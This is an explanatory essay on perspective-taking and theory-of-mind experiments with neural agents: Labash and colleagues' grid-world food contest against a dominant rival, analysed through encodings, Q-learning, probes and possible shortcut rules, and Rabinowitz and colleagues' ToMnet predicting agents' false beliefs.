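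An agent that cannot yet interpret the dominant's position and heading has to rely on the average over all layouts. If the dominant and the food are placed at random on two squares of the 5 × 5 area, the food is ahead of the dominant with probability 10/24, behind it with probability 10/24 and level with it with probability 4/24. A 180-degree view includes the squares directly to the side, so p is 14/24, or about 0.58, and eating every time would lose about 167 points per episode on average. The agent's best policy is therefore to eat nothing until it can tell safe food from unsafe food.

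### From maps to action values

Labash and colleagues wanted to know whether the task is easier to learn with egocentric or allocentric encoding. They expected an allocentric, map-like view might help an agent relate the dominant to the food, since the agent's own position doesn't affect whether the dominant sees the food.

In the allocentric version, the network receives four maps of a 13 × 13 board, with a 1 or a 0 for every square. The maps mark the subordinate, the dominant, the food and the squares the subordinate can currently see. The network needs the last map because a 0 on the food map could mean that a square has no food or that the subordinate can't see it. Two sets of four numbers give the agents' headings as north, south, east or west.

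In the egocentric version, the subordinate is always at the same point on the maps and faces forward, so the network doesn't need the subordinate's position or heading as input. The dominant's heading is given relative to the subordinate, as towards it, in the same direction as it, or to its left or right. The board is 11 × 11, but the maps are 11 × 21 because the subordinate may have up to ten squares to its left or right, depending on where it stands. The group chose the two board sizes to give both networks the same number of weights.

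The actions also come in two versions, both of which include staying put. Allocentric actions move the agent north, south, east or west, while egocentric actions move it forward, backward, left or right. Any move also turns the agent to face the direction it moved.

The maps first go through a convolutional layer with six filters. Each filter is a small set of weights that the network applies to every 3 × 3 patch of the board, so it can detect the same local pattern anywhere. The network then combines the filter outputs with the headings and passes them through two fully connected layers of 32 units each, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer.

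The next layer is a long short-term memory (LSTM) layer with 128 cells. Each cell carries a number from one step to the next, and the network learns how much of the old number to keep and how much new information to add. This lets the subordinate act on where the dominant was, and which way it was facing, after losing sight of it.

The network's output is a Q-value for each of the five actions. A Q-value is an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action now and the best available actions afterwards. Labash and colleagues used a dueling Q-network, which estimates how good the situation is separately from how much the choice of action matters:

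Q(s, a; θ) = V(s; θ_V) + [A(s, a; θ_A) − max_a′ A(s, a′; θ_A)]

The symbols have the following meanings.

- s is the state, or in practice what the network has observed of it, and a is the action under consideration.
- V is the state value, an estimate of how much reward the agent can still expect from this state.
- A is the advantage, a score for how good an action is relative to the others.
- a′ runs over all five actions, so the last term is the highest advantage that any of them has.
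- θ stands for all the network's weights, θ_V for those used to calculate V, and θ_A for those used to calculate A.

The bracket is zero for the action with the highest advantage, so that action's Q-value equals V. The bracket is negative for every other action. Suppose V is 900, moving forward has the highest advantage, 5, and moving left has an advantage of 2. The Q-value is 900 for moving forward and 900 + (2 − 5) = 897 for moving left. All five actions share a single estimate of V, so the network does not have to learn separately for each action that safe food nearby is worth a lot.

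### Training by trial and error

Training changes the Q-values gradually so that each one agrees better with what happened next. In the standard form of Q-learning, which Labash's thesis sets out, the target for an action that earns reward r and leads to a new state s′ is

r + γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′; θ⁻),

or just r if the episode ends there. As before, γ makes later rewards count for less. When the subordinate first eats safe food, the Q-value of that final move rises towards 1000. The move before it then has a higher target, since it leads to a state with a valuable action, and over many updates the value spreads back along the path to the subordinate's starting square.

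The weights θ⁻ belong to a second copy of the network, which changes more slowly. After each update, the program sets θ⁻ to τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻. In the example command in *APES PT*, the study's code repository, τ is 0.001, so the copy moves a thousandth of the way towards the main network each time. If the targets came from the main network, every update would also shift the targets, which can make learning unstable.

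The agent also needs to try actions that do not yet look good. With probability ε it acts at random, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest Q-value. Labash and colleagues started with ε = 1, so that all actions were random, and lowered it to 0.1 over the first 15 million of 20 million training steps. The program stored 1000 past episodes and trained on batches of 16 sampled from them. Consecutive steps of one episode resemble each other, so mixing episodes keeps the network from adjusting too much to the most recent one.

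Twenty million steps, at no more than 100 per episode, make at least 200,000 episodes of the same contest.

### Judging what the dominant sees

To succeed, the subordinate has to judge whether the food is safe and find its way there. Labash and colleagues first tested the judgement on its own. They removed the LSTM from the network and used supervised learning to train the rest of the network to tell whether the dominant sees the food at the first step of an episode.

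The researchers used every possible starting layout, 26,400 for the egocentric version and 32,100 for the allocentric one, and kept a fifth of them for validation. The second number is probably a typo for 31,200, since there are 13 starting rows and 13 × 2,400 = 31,200. They repeated the training from 20 sets of random weights and averaged the results.

With allocentric input, accuracy on the validation layouts was above 90% from the fourth epoch (pass through the training data) and almost perfect by the twentieth. With egocentric input, accuracy had reached only about 83% after 20 epochs.

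Repetition among the layouts may explain part of this gap. The dominant, its heading and the food can be arranged in only 2,400 ways, and each arrangement occurs once for every row in which the subordinate can start. On allocentric maps, these repeats differ only in the square that marks the subordinate, which is irrelevant to the question. If the group divided the layouts at random, almost every arrangement in the validation set had also appeared in training, with the subordinate in a different row. The allocentric network could therefore do very well by memorising arrangements.

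Egocentric maps make memorising harder. When the subordinate starts in a different row, the dominant and the food both shift sideways on the subordinate's maps, so each can appear on any of 75 squares instead of 25. The network has to learn to treat the same arrangement the same way wherever it appears.

The 83% accuracy was measured after 20 passes through about 21,000 layouts, far less training than the reinforcement-learning agents received, so it is not an upper limit on what egocentric input allows.

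### Taking the food

Labash and colleagues then trained new agents by reinforcement learning alone, using all four combinations of vision and actions. They trained each combination seven times with different random seeds and averaged the rewards. Only the fully egocentric agents came close to the highest possible reward. The researchers also started the trained agents from every permitted layout and counted how often the agents took safe food and left unsafe food alone.

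| Vision | Actions | Safe food taken | Unsafe food avoided | Gap between safe and unsafe food taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egocentric | Egocentric | 93.38% | 99.3% | 92.7 points |
| Allocentric | Allocentric | 78.49% | 95.89% | 74.4 points |
| Allocentric | Egocentric | Similar to fully allocentric | Similar to fully allocentric | Similar to fully allocentric |
| Egocentric | Allocentric | 32.59% | – | At most 32.6 points |
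| *An agent that never eats* | | 0% | 100% | 0 points |
| *An agent that always eats* | | 100% | 0% | 0 points |

High avoidance scores are weak evidence of learning, because an agent that stands still for 100 steps scores 100%, and so does one that tries to reach the food and gets lost. The fully allocentric agent scored 95.89%, about four points lower than an agent that does nothing. The preprint describes agents that fell into loops during testing, when no random actions could break them out. On an unsafe trial, such a loop would count as a correct decision to avoid the food.

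The last column accounts for this by giving the percentage of safe food the agent took minus the percentage of unsafe food it took. This difference is zero for any agent that behaves the same way whether or not the dominant is watching. The fully egocentric agent took 93.38% of safe food and 0.7% of unsafe food, so it had clearly learned to respond to something correlated with the dominant's view. The fully allocentric agent had too, though less reliably.

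Most of the errors were failures to eat safe food. The fully egocentric agent missed 6.6% of it, about nine times the rate at which it ate unsafe food. Some of these misses may be misjudgements and others failures of navigation, but the percentages do not separate the two.

Any of these layouts could also start a training episode. With at least 200,000 training episodes and fewer than 32,000 layouts, an agent would have met most of them several times. The scores therefore measure how well the agents learned the contest, but not whether they could handle a kind of situation they had never met.

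Labash and colleagues think the agents used simpler cues than the dominant's view, and do not claim that any agent reconstructed that view. However, the internal activity of three of the four types of agent was enough for a linear probe to predict whether the dominant saw the food.

### Why did the better encoding for judging earn less?

Agents that received allocentric input could more easily judge whether the dominant saw the food, yet they earned less reward than the fully egocentric agents. Labash and colleagues attribute the lower reward to the need to turn the judgement into movement.

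With egocentric vision and actions, moving towards the food is easy to learn. If the food is ahead, the agent should move forward, and if the food is to the left, it should move left. These rules hold on every square of the board and for every heading.

With egocentric vision and allocentric actions, the same view can require different actions. When the food is straight ahead, the correct move is north if the agent faces north and east if it faces east, but its input does not include its heading. It starts out facing east and has to remember its turns to track its heading from there. The agent with this combination took only 32.59% of safe food. The most successful agent also had egocentric vision, so vision alone can't explain the failure.

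The rewards also make it unlikely that poor judgement was the main problem. An agent that was right only 83% of the time when it judged food safe would still gain 660 points on average from eating it. Such an agent should eat often and sometimes be penalised, but this agent left most of the safe food uneaten.

Allocentric vision causes a different difficulty. Labash and colleagues suggest that an agent with this vision has to take its own heading into account before it can choose a move. That is true if its actions are egocentric. If they are allocentric, the agent can move north whichever way it faces, so it only has to compare its own position with the food's. But it may have to learn this comparison for many pairs of squares, because food three squares north of the agent appears in a different place on an allocentric map for each square the agent might stand on. On an egocentric map, that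 food appears in the same place whenever the agent faces north.

Allocentric maps help the subordinate judge what the dominant sees, because the dominant and the food stay in place on the map while the subordinate moves. Getting to the food is easier with egocentric maps, which show directly where it is relative to the subordinate. Egocentric maps may help learning more, since an agent that cannot find its way to the food rarely discovers whether eating it would have been rewarded. Labash and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. One test would be to give an agent egocentric maps for steering and allocentric maps for judging what the dominant sees.

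The preprint had come to the opposite conclusion. Its agents with allocentric vision took 75% of safe food and avoided 90% of unsafe food, while those with egocentric vision learned only the easiest level, in which neither the food nor the dominant ever changed position. Labash and colleagues suggested that an agent might have to convert what it sees into allocentric form before it can take another's perspective. But all the agents in the preprint moved up, down, left or right on a fixed map, so egocentric vision was always combined with allocentric actions, the combination that did worst in 2020. Once the group had tried all four combinations, the apparent advantage of allocentric vision for the whole task disappeared.

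Changing how the agent moves was enough to reverse the preprint's result, which matters for anyone drawing conclusions about animals from such a model. The original result had fitted a plausible account of the brain, in which structures such as the hippocampus turn an egocentric view into a map and perspective taking depends on that map. Labash and colleagues add that the food was always in the subordinate's view at the start, which they compare to walking towards a building one can already see. A map might be more useful if the agent had to search for the food.

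### A comparison with an agent that cannot see its rival

An agent that learns everything it can about the board without observing the rival is a more demanding baseline than one that never eats. *The SocialAI School* (2023), which presents a set of simulated social tasks, includes this comparison in another version of the chimpanzee contest. The agent earns a reward for eating an apple only if a second character, the peer, cannot see the apple at that moment. The board is open in one version and has obstacles that block the peer's view in the other.

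An agent could take a shortcut by ignoring the peer and learning that an apple surrounded by obstacles is usually safe. The researchers therefore trained a second agent under the same rules but removed the peer from its observations. They trained a third with no peer on the board, so it earned a reward for every apple it ate. They ran each agent with eight random seeds.

The agent that could see the peer did better than the one that could not, so it was using the peer's position or heading as well as the layout of the board. But it did worse than the agent that was alone on the board. *The SocialAI School* takes this gap as a sign that the agent only partly inferred the peer's field of view. Some of the gap may be unavoidable. If the peer sometimes watches the apple for a whole episode, even an agent that judged the peer's view perfectly would get less reward than one with no peer.

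## Did the agent take the dominant's perspective or use a visibility cue?

The fully egocentric agent took most of the safe food and almost none of the unsafe food, so it had some way to tell them apart. On an open board, it could do this by comparing the food's position with the dominant's position and heading, without representing what the dominant sees.

### How little the task requires

Number the columns from west to east and the rows from south to north. Put the dominant at d = (6, 5) and the food at f = (8, 7), so that f − d = (2, 2). If the dominant faces north, h = (0, 1) and

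(f − d) · h = 2 × 0 + 2 × 1 = 2.

This is not negative, so the dominant sees the food, and eating it carries a penalty of 1000 points. If the dominant turns around to face south, h = (0, −1), the result is −2 and the food is safe. Distance does not affect whether the dominant sees the food, and nothing can block its view.

Food at (8, 5), level with the dominant, gives exactly zero if the dominant faces north. Two details suggest that the simulator counts such food as seen. First, agents with a 180-degree view on an 11 × 11 board receive maps 11 squares deep, which leaves room for their own row. Second, the simulator uses shadow casting. RogueBasin's *Shadow casting*, a wiki page for game programmers, defines a square as visible if a clear line runs from the centre of the viewer's square to any point in it. A square directly beside the dominant meets that condition because its front half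 is within view. Under the opposite convention, the agent would have to learn "greater than zero" instead of "zero or more", which is no harder.

Four units of a neural network are enough to apply the rule, and the agents' first fully connected layer alone has 32. One unit takes the number of rows the food is north of the dominant, adds one, and subtracts five unless the dominant faces north. It outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. The food is never more than four rows north within the 5 × 5 area, so this unit is active only if the dominant faces north and the food is level with it or ahead. With one such unit for each heading, one of the four is active exactly when the dominant sees the food.

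The agents may not even have learned a general rule. There are only 2,400 arrangements of dominant, heading and food, and the LSTM layer has about 82,000 weights, so the network could have memorized many of the answers separately. The published scores don't rule this out, because the test layouts could also have appeared in training.

In the easiest level of the 2019 preprint by Labash and colleagues, only the dominant's heading changed between episodes, and the food was safe whenever the dominant faced up or left. Agents with either kind of vision came close to the highest possible reward, and an observer would have seen them take food only when the dominant was looking elsewhere. But an agent could do this without considering the food's position, by following the simple rule "eat if the dominant faces up or left." That rule would be wrong every time if the food moved to the diagonally opposite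 side of the dominant.

### What the reward supplied

Each time the agent ate, its reward depended on whether the dominant could see the food, which was the fact the agent was supposed to discover. The reward therefore worked much like a label in supervised learning, except that the agent had to reach the food to get it.

Chimpanzees get no such signal. A subordinate loses food when a dominant comes and takes it, and whether that happens depends on how hungry the dominant is and how far it has to walk, as well as on what it sees. To learn from experience that seeing matters, the subordinate has to separate the effect of seeing from everything else that affects what dominants do.

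The group's 2017 contest, which penalised closeness to the dominant, was more like this. Labash suggests that the best network from that contest left the food alone in several tests because the food was nearer the dominant, which would have reached such food first during training. If so, the network had learned to avoid one side of the board, whether or not the dominant had seen the food there.

Aru and Vicente argue that mindreading has no single quantity to reward. Its possible purposes, such as communication and deception, are hard to express as a reward, and it probably arises from many processes with different objectives. Rewarding the agent for eating food the dominant cannot see makes the problem manageable, but the agent then needs to learn only to distinguish that food from food the dominant can see. Aru and Vicente still take the agent's behaviour as evidence that reinforcement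 learning can produce at least part of perspective taking. They describe the agent as behaving "as if" it took into account what the dominant can see.

### What the linear probes found

Labash and colleagues also looked inside the trained networks. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of a layer's values that best separates two classes, here food the dominant sees and food it does not see. They applied it at eight points in each of the four types of agent:

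- the raw input
- the output of the convolutional layer
- the same output with the headings added
- the first and second fully connected layers
- the LSTM layer
- a further fully connected layer
- the Q-values

In three of the four types, the probe reliably predicted whether the dominant saw the food. Accuracy rose through the network and fell slightly near the output. Labash and colleagues place the peak "around the last convolutional layer and the LSTM layer". They probably mean the last fully connected layer before the LSTM, since the network has only one convolutional layer and receives the headings after that layer. Without the dominant's heading, no probe could exceed 58% accuracy on starting layouts, which is the score for always predicting "seen".

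The raw input determines the answer, but no weighted sum can extract it in every layout. Suppose the weights score food higher the further north it is. That is right if the dominant faces north, but if it faces south, the same food should score lower. The heading can only add the same amount to every score in a weighted sum, so it can't reverse their order. A probe that succeeds in a later layer therefore shows that the network has combined the heading with the positions. Layers with random weights also mix their inputs, so running the same probe on an untrained network would show how much of this came from learning.

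It is harder to show that the agent used this information. The information could be read from the networks of three of the four types of agent, but only one type did well. So at least two types had networks that contained the information and still left a good deal of safe food uneaten.

The probe also can't distinguish what the dominant sees from what will be punished. In this contest, the agent loses 1000 points for eating food if, and only if, the dominant sees it. A layer that represents only "this food is bad" would therefore give the same probe result as one that represents "the dominant sees this food". Any successful agent needs a signal like this near its output, because its highest Q-value should be close to 1000 beside safe food and slightly below zero beside unsafe food. Successful probing of those layers therefore adds little to the evidence from the agent's behaviour.

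*Mind the Gap* (Aru, Labash and colleagues, 2022), a review of deep-learning research on theory of mind, recommends following a probe with ablation, or removing the part of the network that seems to carry the information. If the agent still solves the task, it did not need that part. Ablation would show whether the agent depends on the signal, but the signal could still represent punishment rather than what the dominant sees.

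### Level 0 perspective taking

Labash and colleagues think the agents relied on simpler cues because the only thing about the dominant's view that affected the reward was whether it contained the food. In their account, the agents learned how reward relates to the food and to the dominant's position and heading. They regard this as a very low-level but concrete mechanism of perspective taking.

They call the result level 0 perspective taking, which they define as "achieving perspective taking level 1 behavior after extensive training". The name adds a level below Flavell's two. A preprint version said that the agents mastered level 1 perspective taking, but the published paper says only that they mastered tasks used to test for it.

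Level 0 is a useful warning against treating the agents' scores like those of untrained chimpanzees. But it is defined by how the agent acquired the behaviour, not how the agent produces it. It would include both a network that learned to reconstruct the dominant's whole view over millions of training steps and one that memorised 2,400 arrangements.

### Is a coordinate transformation perspective taking?

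Labash and colleagues anticipate the objection that the agents learned a coordinate transformation rather than true perspective taking. They reply that similar transformations in the parietal cortex and hippocampus of mammals also support basic perspective taking in animals.

The geometry partly supports this reply. Subtracting d from f gives the food's position relative to the dominant, and multiplying the result by h gives how far ahead of the dominant the food is. An animal must do something similar to work out what a rival can see from the rival's position.

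To succeed in the contest, the agent needs only to distinguish food ahead of the dominant from food behind it. A full change to the dominant's coordinates would also give how far ahead or behind the food is, and how far to the left or right. An agent could score perfectly without registering whether the food is on the dominant's left or right, although anything that deserves to be called the dominant's view would include that. Researchers could train a probe to look for this left-right information, using layouts in which it makes no difference to the reward.

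The same transformation applies to objects that cannot see. If the dominant were replaced with a lamp that lit half the board, and the agent were penalised for eating food in the light, the maps, the rewards and the best policy would stay the same, and so would the trained network. The transformation may well be a component of perspective taking in animals, but an agent can learn it in this contest without treating the dominant as something that sees.

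### The argument about shortcuts

In *Mind the Gap*, Aru and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the food contest, use it as an example of the wider problem of shortcuts. A shortcut is a simple rule that earns a high score without the process the researchers had in mind, as when an image classifier recognises objects by their backgrounds. They list the two agents' positions and headings, together with the food's position, as a possible shortcut in the contest, but stress that they are not saying the agent used it. This is more cautious than the 2020 paper's statement that the agents used simpler cues, and it fits the evidence better, since neither paper reports an experiment that identifies the rule.

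The comparison with image classifiers is limited because no layout in the published contest could expose the half-plane rule. A classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them will fail on a photograph of a cow on a beach, which can expose the shortcut. The half-plane rule never fails on an open board, where the dominant sees everything in front of it and nothing else. The experimenter therefore has to change the contest to detect the rule.

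Aru and colleagues think new or harder tasks alone will not solve the problem. In repeated games where two players choose whether to cooperate, an agent can do well by copying the other player's last move, without any model of that player. Even in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, an agent might exploit statistical regularities instead of reasoning about what its partners believe. The agent is trained only to earn reward, and no known task requires theory of mind.

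Aru and colleagues recommend training agents in open-ended environments with many different tasks and keeping theory of mind tests for evaluation. Nobody thinks children acquire theory of mind by repeatedly taking the Sally-Anne test. In XLand, one such environment, agents play a wide range of cooperative and competitive games, but Aru and colleagues note that nobody knew whether agents trained there had learned anything like theory of mind. Varied training makes a rule tied to one layout less useful, but agents could still learn some other rule simpler than the intended one.

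Researchers can also look for shortcuts before training. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026), a paper on theory-of-mind questions for language models, describes asking an advanced model to find rules that would solve a dataset without the intended reasoning. This method found about 80% of the simple shortcuts. A similar check would probably have found the half-plane rule in the food contest, because the rule follows directly from the 180-degree view and the absence of walls.

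An agent that uses a shortcut can still resemble a person. Aru and colleagues point out that adults also fall back on general knowledge and rules of thumb when another task occupies them. According to one influential theory, people have an automatic, inflexible system for tracking others' mental states and a more flexible one that develops later. An agent that relied on a fixed rule might resemble the automatic system, but the published contest did not test whether it could be flexible.

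### How the apes' task differed

Unlike the agents, the chimpanzees had no training on the task. They also had to notice which way a rival was facing from its head and body, and to treat that as important, whereas the agents received the dominant's heading as a separate input with only four possible values. Animals may have inherited a tendency to attend to where others are facing. Aru and Vicente cite evidence that human newborns prefer to look at faces, and argue that such biases direct learning towards other people.

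Barriers matter more for interpreting the results. In the chimpanzees' barrier test, both pieces of food lay in front of the dominant and only one was hidden. The half-plane rule treats both pieces as seen, so a subordinate relying on it would have had no reason to prefer either. Chimpanzees that preferred the hidden piece must have been responding to something else, either the dominant's line of sight or the barrier itself.

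The 2001 experiments also depended on what the dominant had seen earlier, which the published grid world leaves out.

### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simulator, *APES*, already had most of what a stricter experiment would need. Its walls could serve as opaque barriers and its water as transparent ones. The network in the 2019 preprint also had an input map for obstacles, but the map was empty in every experiment.

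| Test | Half-plane rule | Current line of sight | Record of what the dominant has seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opaque barrier always stands between the dominant and the food | Leave | Eat | Eat |
| A see-through barrier stands between them | Leave | Leave | Leave |
| The dominant saw the food, then turned away | Eat | Eat | Leave |
| The food appeared after the dominant turned away | Eat | Eat | Eat |

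For a fair barrier test, the agent should learn about the barriers only from its own experience. Researchers could first train it to search alone for food around two new kinds of barrier, one opaque and one see-through. It would then learn the contest on boards where neither kind came between the dominant and the food. In the test, the dominant might stand at (6, 5), facing east, with the food at (8, 5) and a barrier at (7, 5). The half-plane rule gives 2 for both kinds of barrier, so an agent that follows it will leave the food alone in both cases. An agent that applies what it learned about its own view will eat the food only when the barrier is opaque.

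Kano et al. used the same logic with apes. Discover Wildlife reports that the barriers looked alike from a distance, so the apes could know only from their own experience whether the person could see through one. An agent that passed such a test might still be following a rule about unbroken lines between a rival and food, but it would have extended that rule from its own view to another's without being rewarded for it.

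Testing whether the agent tracks what the dominant saw earlier requires a different reward. Suppose the dominant faces north from (6, 5) while the food is at (8, 7), and then turns south. Under the published reward, the food becomes safe at once, although a real dominant would remember it and come back for it. The program that controlled the dominant in 2017 stored everything the dominant had seen. If that program were used again and the agent were penalized for running into the dominant, what the dominant saw earlier would affect the outcome. The researchers could then compare trials in which the food was there before the dominant turned with trials in which it appeared afterwards. Both end with the same scene, so only an agent that had kept track of the earlier events could treat them differently. Labash and colleagues list tasks of this kind among their plans.

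Swapping the roles would separate what a rival sees from what is dangerous. The trained subordinate would become the dominant, and its rival would see only one of two pieces of food on the board. The new dominant would no longer risk a penalty, and it should take the visible piece first, as the chimpanzees did when they were dominant. If it had learned only that food visible to a rival is bad, it would have to unlearn this. An agent that separately represents what the rival sees could keep that representation and change only its response, so it should adapt in fewer trials than a network that starts from random weights. Labash had suggested letting learning networks control all the agents, which could give each network experience of both roles, as most of the chimpanzees had.

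## How does a network learn to predict that an agent will act on a false belief?

A network can also learn about other agents just by watching them. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a network called ToMnet to observe an agent in a grid world and predict what it will do next. Unlike the subordinate in the food contest, ToMnet takes no actions and earns no reward. It learns by supervised learning, with what the agent went on to do as the correct answer. It also receives the whole grid at every step, while the agent usually sees only part of it.

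ToMnet has information that the other agent lacks, as the subordinate chimpanzee did in the misinformed condition of the 2001 experiment. But ToMnet has to predict where the other agent will go, as a child does in the Sally-Anne test.

In the experiments below, no training label records what an agent saw or believed. If ToMnet learns to account for what an agent has missed, it is because doing so makes its predictions more accurate.

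### The agents in the mazes

Each maze is an 11 × 11 grid with up to six randomly placed walls. It contains four coloured objects and a fifth item called the subgoal. An agent earns 1 point for stepping on the subgoal and 1 for stepping on the object of its preferred colour. Stepping on any of the four coloured objects ends the episode, so an agent can earn both points only by visiting the subgoal first. The agent loses 0.005 points with each move.

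The agents are neural networks that Rabinowitz and colleagues had already trained by reinforcement learning for more than 100 million steps. In the main false-belief experiment, each agent sees a 5 × 5 window centred on its square. It also has an LSTM, so it can go back to an object it passed earlier.

The researchers trained 33 networks of each kind from different random weights and kept the 20 that earned the most. They used ten to train ToMnet and ten to test it. They turned each network into four agents with different preferences by switching the inputs for the different colours, giving 40 agents for training and 40 for testing. The test agents were not in ToMnet's training data, but they came from only ten separately trained networks. The experiment therefore tests predictions about new agents produced by the same procedure as the ones used in training.

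### The three parts of ToMnet

The character net summarises how an agent has behaved in the past. Let τᵢⱼ be the record of agent i in past episode j, which lists the state of the board and the agent's action at every step. The character net, f_θ, turns each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its input. Here the list has eight numbers. ToMnet adds up the embeddings from all the past episodes, of which there are four in the false-belief experiments:

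e_char = Σⱼ f_θ(τᵢⱼ)

The mental state net, g_φ, reads the current episode up to the previous step, together with the character embedding:

e_mental = g_φ(τ_current up to t − 1, e_char)

Its output contains 32 numbers for each of the 121 squares, so it can keep track of where things happened.

The prediction net combines both embeddings with the current board, x_t, and makes three kinds of prediction:

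- the probability of each next action, π̂(a | x_t, e_char, e_mental), where the agent can move up, down, left or right, or stay put
- the probability that the agent will consume each object by the end of the episode
- the squares the agent will occupy in future, with more weight on the near future

The last of these is known as a successor representation. For a square s, its true value is

SR_γ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_Δt γ^Δt I(s_{t+Δt} = s),

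where I is 1 if the agent is on square s after Δt steps and 0 otherwise, and Z makes the values for all squares add up to 1. Suppose an agent is on square A now, moves to B and then finishes on C. With γ = 0.5, the three squares get weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, which become 57%, 29% and 14% after dividing by the total. ToMnet predicts this for γ = 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, so it has to forecast both the next few steps and the longer route.

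For each training example, the program cuts an episode at a random step. The mental state net reads the part before the cut, and the prediction net predicts what comes after it. The error for the next action is −log π̂(a), where a is the action the agent took. This error is 0.22 if ToMnet gave that action a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave it a probability of 0.1. The program adds up the errors for the three kinds of prediction with equal weight and adjusts all three nets together. Rabinowitz and colleagues trained ToMnet on 2 million batches of 16 examples, or 32 million examples.

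### Learning to learn about new agents

ToMnet has to predict how new agents will behave from a few episodes of their past behaviour. Its training uses the same task, since each example presents an unlabelled agent and a small sample of its past behaviour. Learning how to learn quickly from a small sample is called meta-learning.

Rabinowitz and colleagues distinguish a general model, stored in ToMnet's weights, from an agent-specific model, which consists of the embeddings. The weights stay fixed after training and capture what the agents have in common, while ToMnet computes new embeddings for each agent. The general model supplies a prior, or expectation before seeing any evidence about a particular agent, and the embeddings update it.

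Their simplest experiment shows how the two interact. Each agent chose among the five actions at random, with fixed probabilities of its own. In some populations, most agents nearly always repeated one action, while in others they mixed their actions more evenly. The researchers drew each agent's probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random sets of probabilities, in which a small value of α produces agents with one dominant action. After one observed move to the left, the best estimate of the probability that the agent will go left again is

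(1 + α) / (1 + 5α).

After seeing an agent take an action once, an ideal observer would give a 96% probability to the agent repeating it in a population with α = 0.01, but only 25% in one with α = 3. ToMnet's predictions were close to the best possible for the population it had trained on, and worse for agents from other populations.

In another experiment, a fifth of the agents received a large penalty for every move and so generally went for the nearest object. When ToMnet's input showed an agent taking a long route to an orange object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would seek orange again from anywhere in a new maze. When the input showed an agent taking the shortest path to a green object, ToMnet predicted that the agent would generally go for nearby objects.

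Rabinowitz and colleagues also measured how much each part of ToMnet contributed. They used a population in which some agents were blind, some could see but had no memory, and some had both. The table gives the average errors for agents that were not used to train ToMnet.

| Version of ToMnet | Next action | Objects consumed | Future positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction net alone | 1.12 | 0.36 | 2.53 |
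| With the mental state net | 0.98 | 0.30 | 2.29 |
| With the character net | 0.86 | 0.16 | 2.21 |
| With both | 0.73 | 0.14 | 2.04 |
| Both, but with another agent's mental state embedding | 1.20 | 0.23 | 2.33 |
| Both, but with another agent's character embedding | 1.69 | 0.78 | 3.19 |

An error of 0.73 means a typical probability of 48% for the action the agent took, compared with 33% for the prediction net alone. Guessing uniformly among the five actions would give an error of 1.61, so ToMnet did worse than that when it received the wrong agent's character embedding. The prediction net evidently relies on both embeddings. The linear probes in the food contest could not show this kind of dependence.

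### Objects that swap places

To create false beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues gave the four coloured objects a 10% chance of instantly swapping places at random when an agent stepped on the subgoal. The agent could notice the swap only if it changed squares within its view. If the whole swap happened out of sight, the agent's input was the same as if nothing had happened, so its memory and next action were the same too. It would head for the place where it had last seen its preferred object.

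The agents had experienced swaps in training and had learned to correct themselves when they found that an object had moved. ToMnet received the whole board, so it could detect every swap immediately. To predict the agent's next move correctly, its prediction could not rely on the agent having the same information.

Few training examples were directly relevant to predicting how an agent acts on a false belief. Only a tenth of visits to the subgoal caused a swap, the agent could see many of the swaps, and the program cut each episode at a random step, which would seldom fall just after a swap.

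### A hand-made Sally-Anne trial

The researchers first tested ToMnet on hand-designed scenes. They forced the agent along a fixed path, so ToMnet had to predict only the agent's response at the end. Suppose the subgoal is four squares to the right of a blue object, and blue is the agent's preferred colour.

1. ToMnet receives records of past episodes that reveal the agent's preference for blue.
2. The agent passes within sight of the blue object and walks right until it reaches the subgoal. The blue object is now outside its 5 × 5 window.
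3. The objects swap places. ToMnet's input shows the blue object somewhere else, while nothing changes in the agent's window.
4. ToMnet predicts the agent's next action. The correct prediction is that the agent will turn back to the left, as it would have done without the swap.

If the subgoal is only two squares from the blue object, the agent sees the object disappear and no longer has a reason to go left, so ToMnet should predict that a move to the left is much less likely.

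Rabinowitz and colleagues ran each scene with and without a swap and calculated how much the swap reduced the probability of turning back:

Δπ_L = [π(left | no swap) − π(left | swap)] / π(left | no swap) × 100%

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2, for example, Δπ_L is 75%. If the swap makes no difference, it is zero.

Agents were much less likely to turn back after swaps up to two squares away, but swaps further away did not change that probability. ToMnet also predicted that agents would be much less likely to turn back after swaps they could see, and that they would keep to their old plan after swaps far away.

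Δπ_L is a relative measure, so it shows whether a swap changes ToMnet's prediction, but not the probability ToMnet assigns to the agent returning. It would be zero if ToMnet gave the move left a probability of 0.8 both with and without the swap, and also if that probability were 0.2 both times. ToMnet's low overall error in predicting actions makes the second case less of a concern, but that error was measured on ordinary episodes, not on these scenes.

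### Swaps in ordinary mazes

Scenes built by hand may happen to suit the network, so Rabinowitz and colleagues also tested ToMnet on randomly generated mazes. They let each test agent move freely until it reached the subgoal, and kept the episodes in which it had seen its preferred object along the way. They then created two continuations of each episode, one with a swap and one without.

They compared the two versions using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how different two sets of probabilities are. For sets P and Q with average M = (P + Q)/2, it is

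D_JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M).

With logarithms to base 2, the Jensen-Shannon divergence runs from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 1 for sets with no overlap. For example, if an agent would go left with probability 0.9 and up with probability 0.1 without a swap, and a swap reverses these probabilities, the divergence is 0.53. The researchers calculated the divergence for both the agents' true probabilities and ToMnet's predictions.

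The agents often changed their next action after a swap within two squares, but not after one they could not see. ToMnet also predicted larger changes for nearby swaps. However, its predictions had no sharp boundary at two squares, and it sometimes predicted that agents would respond to swaps they could not see. Children who fail the Sally-Anne test make the same kind of mistake, although ToMnet made it only to a degree.

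Even an unseen swap eventually affects an agent, when it gets close enough to find its preferred object missing and starts to search. ToMnet also predicted this delayed effect. After distant swaps, its forecasts of the agent's future positions changed, although its predictions of the next action changed little.

Rabinowitz and colleagues then trained ToMnet on a mixed population of agents whose windows ranged up to 9 × 9 squares. Its input did not specify how far each agent could see, so it had to infer this from past episodes. ToMnet correctly predicted that agents with a 9 × 9 window would respond to swaps further away than agents with a 3 × 3 window.

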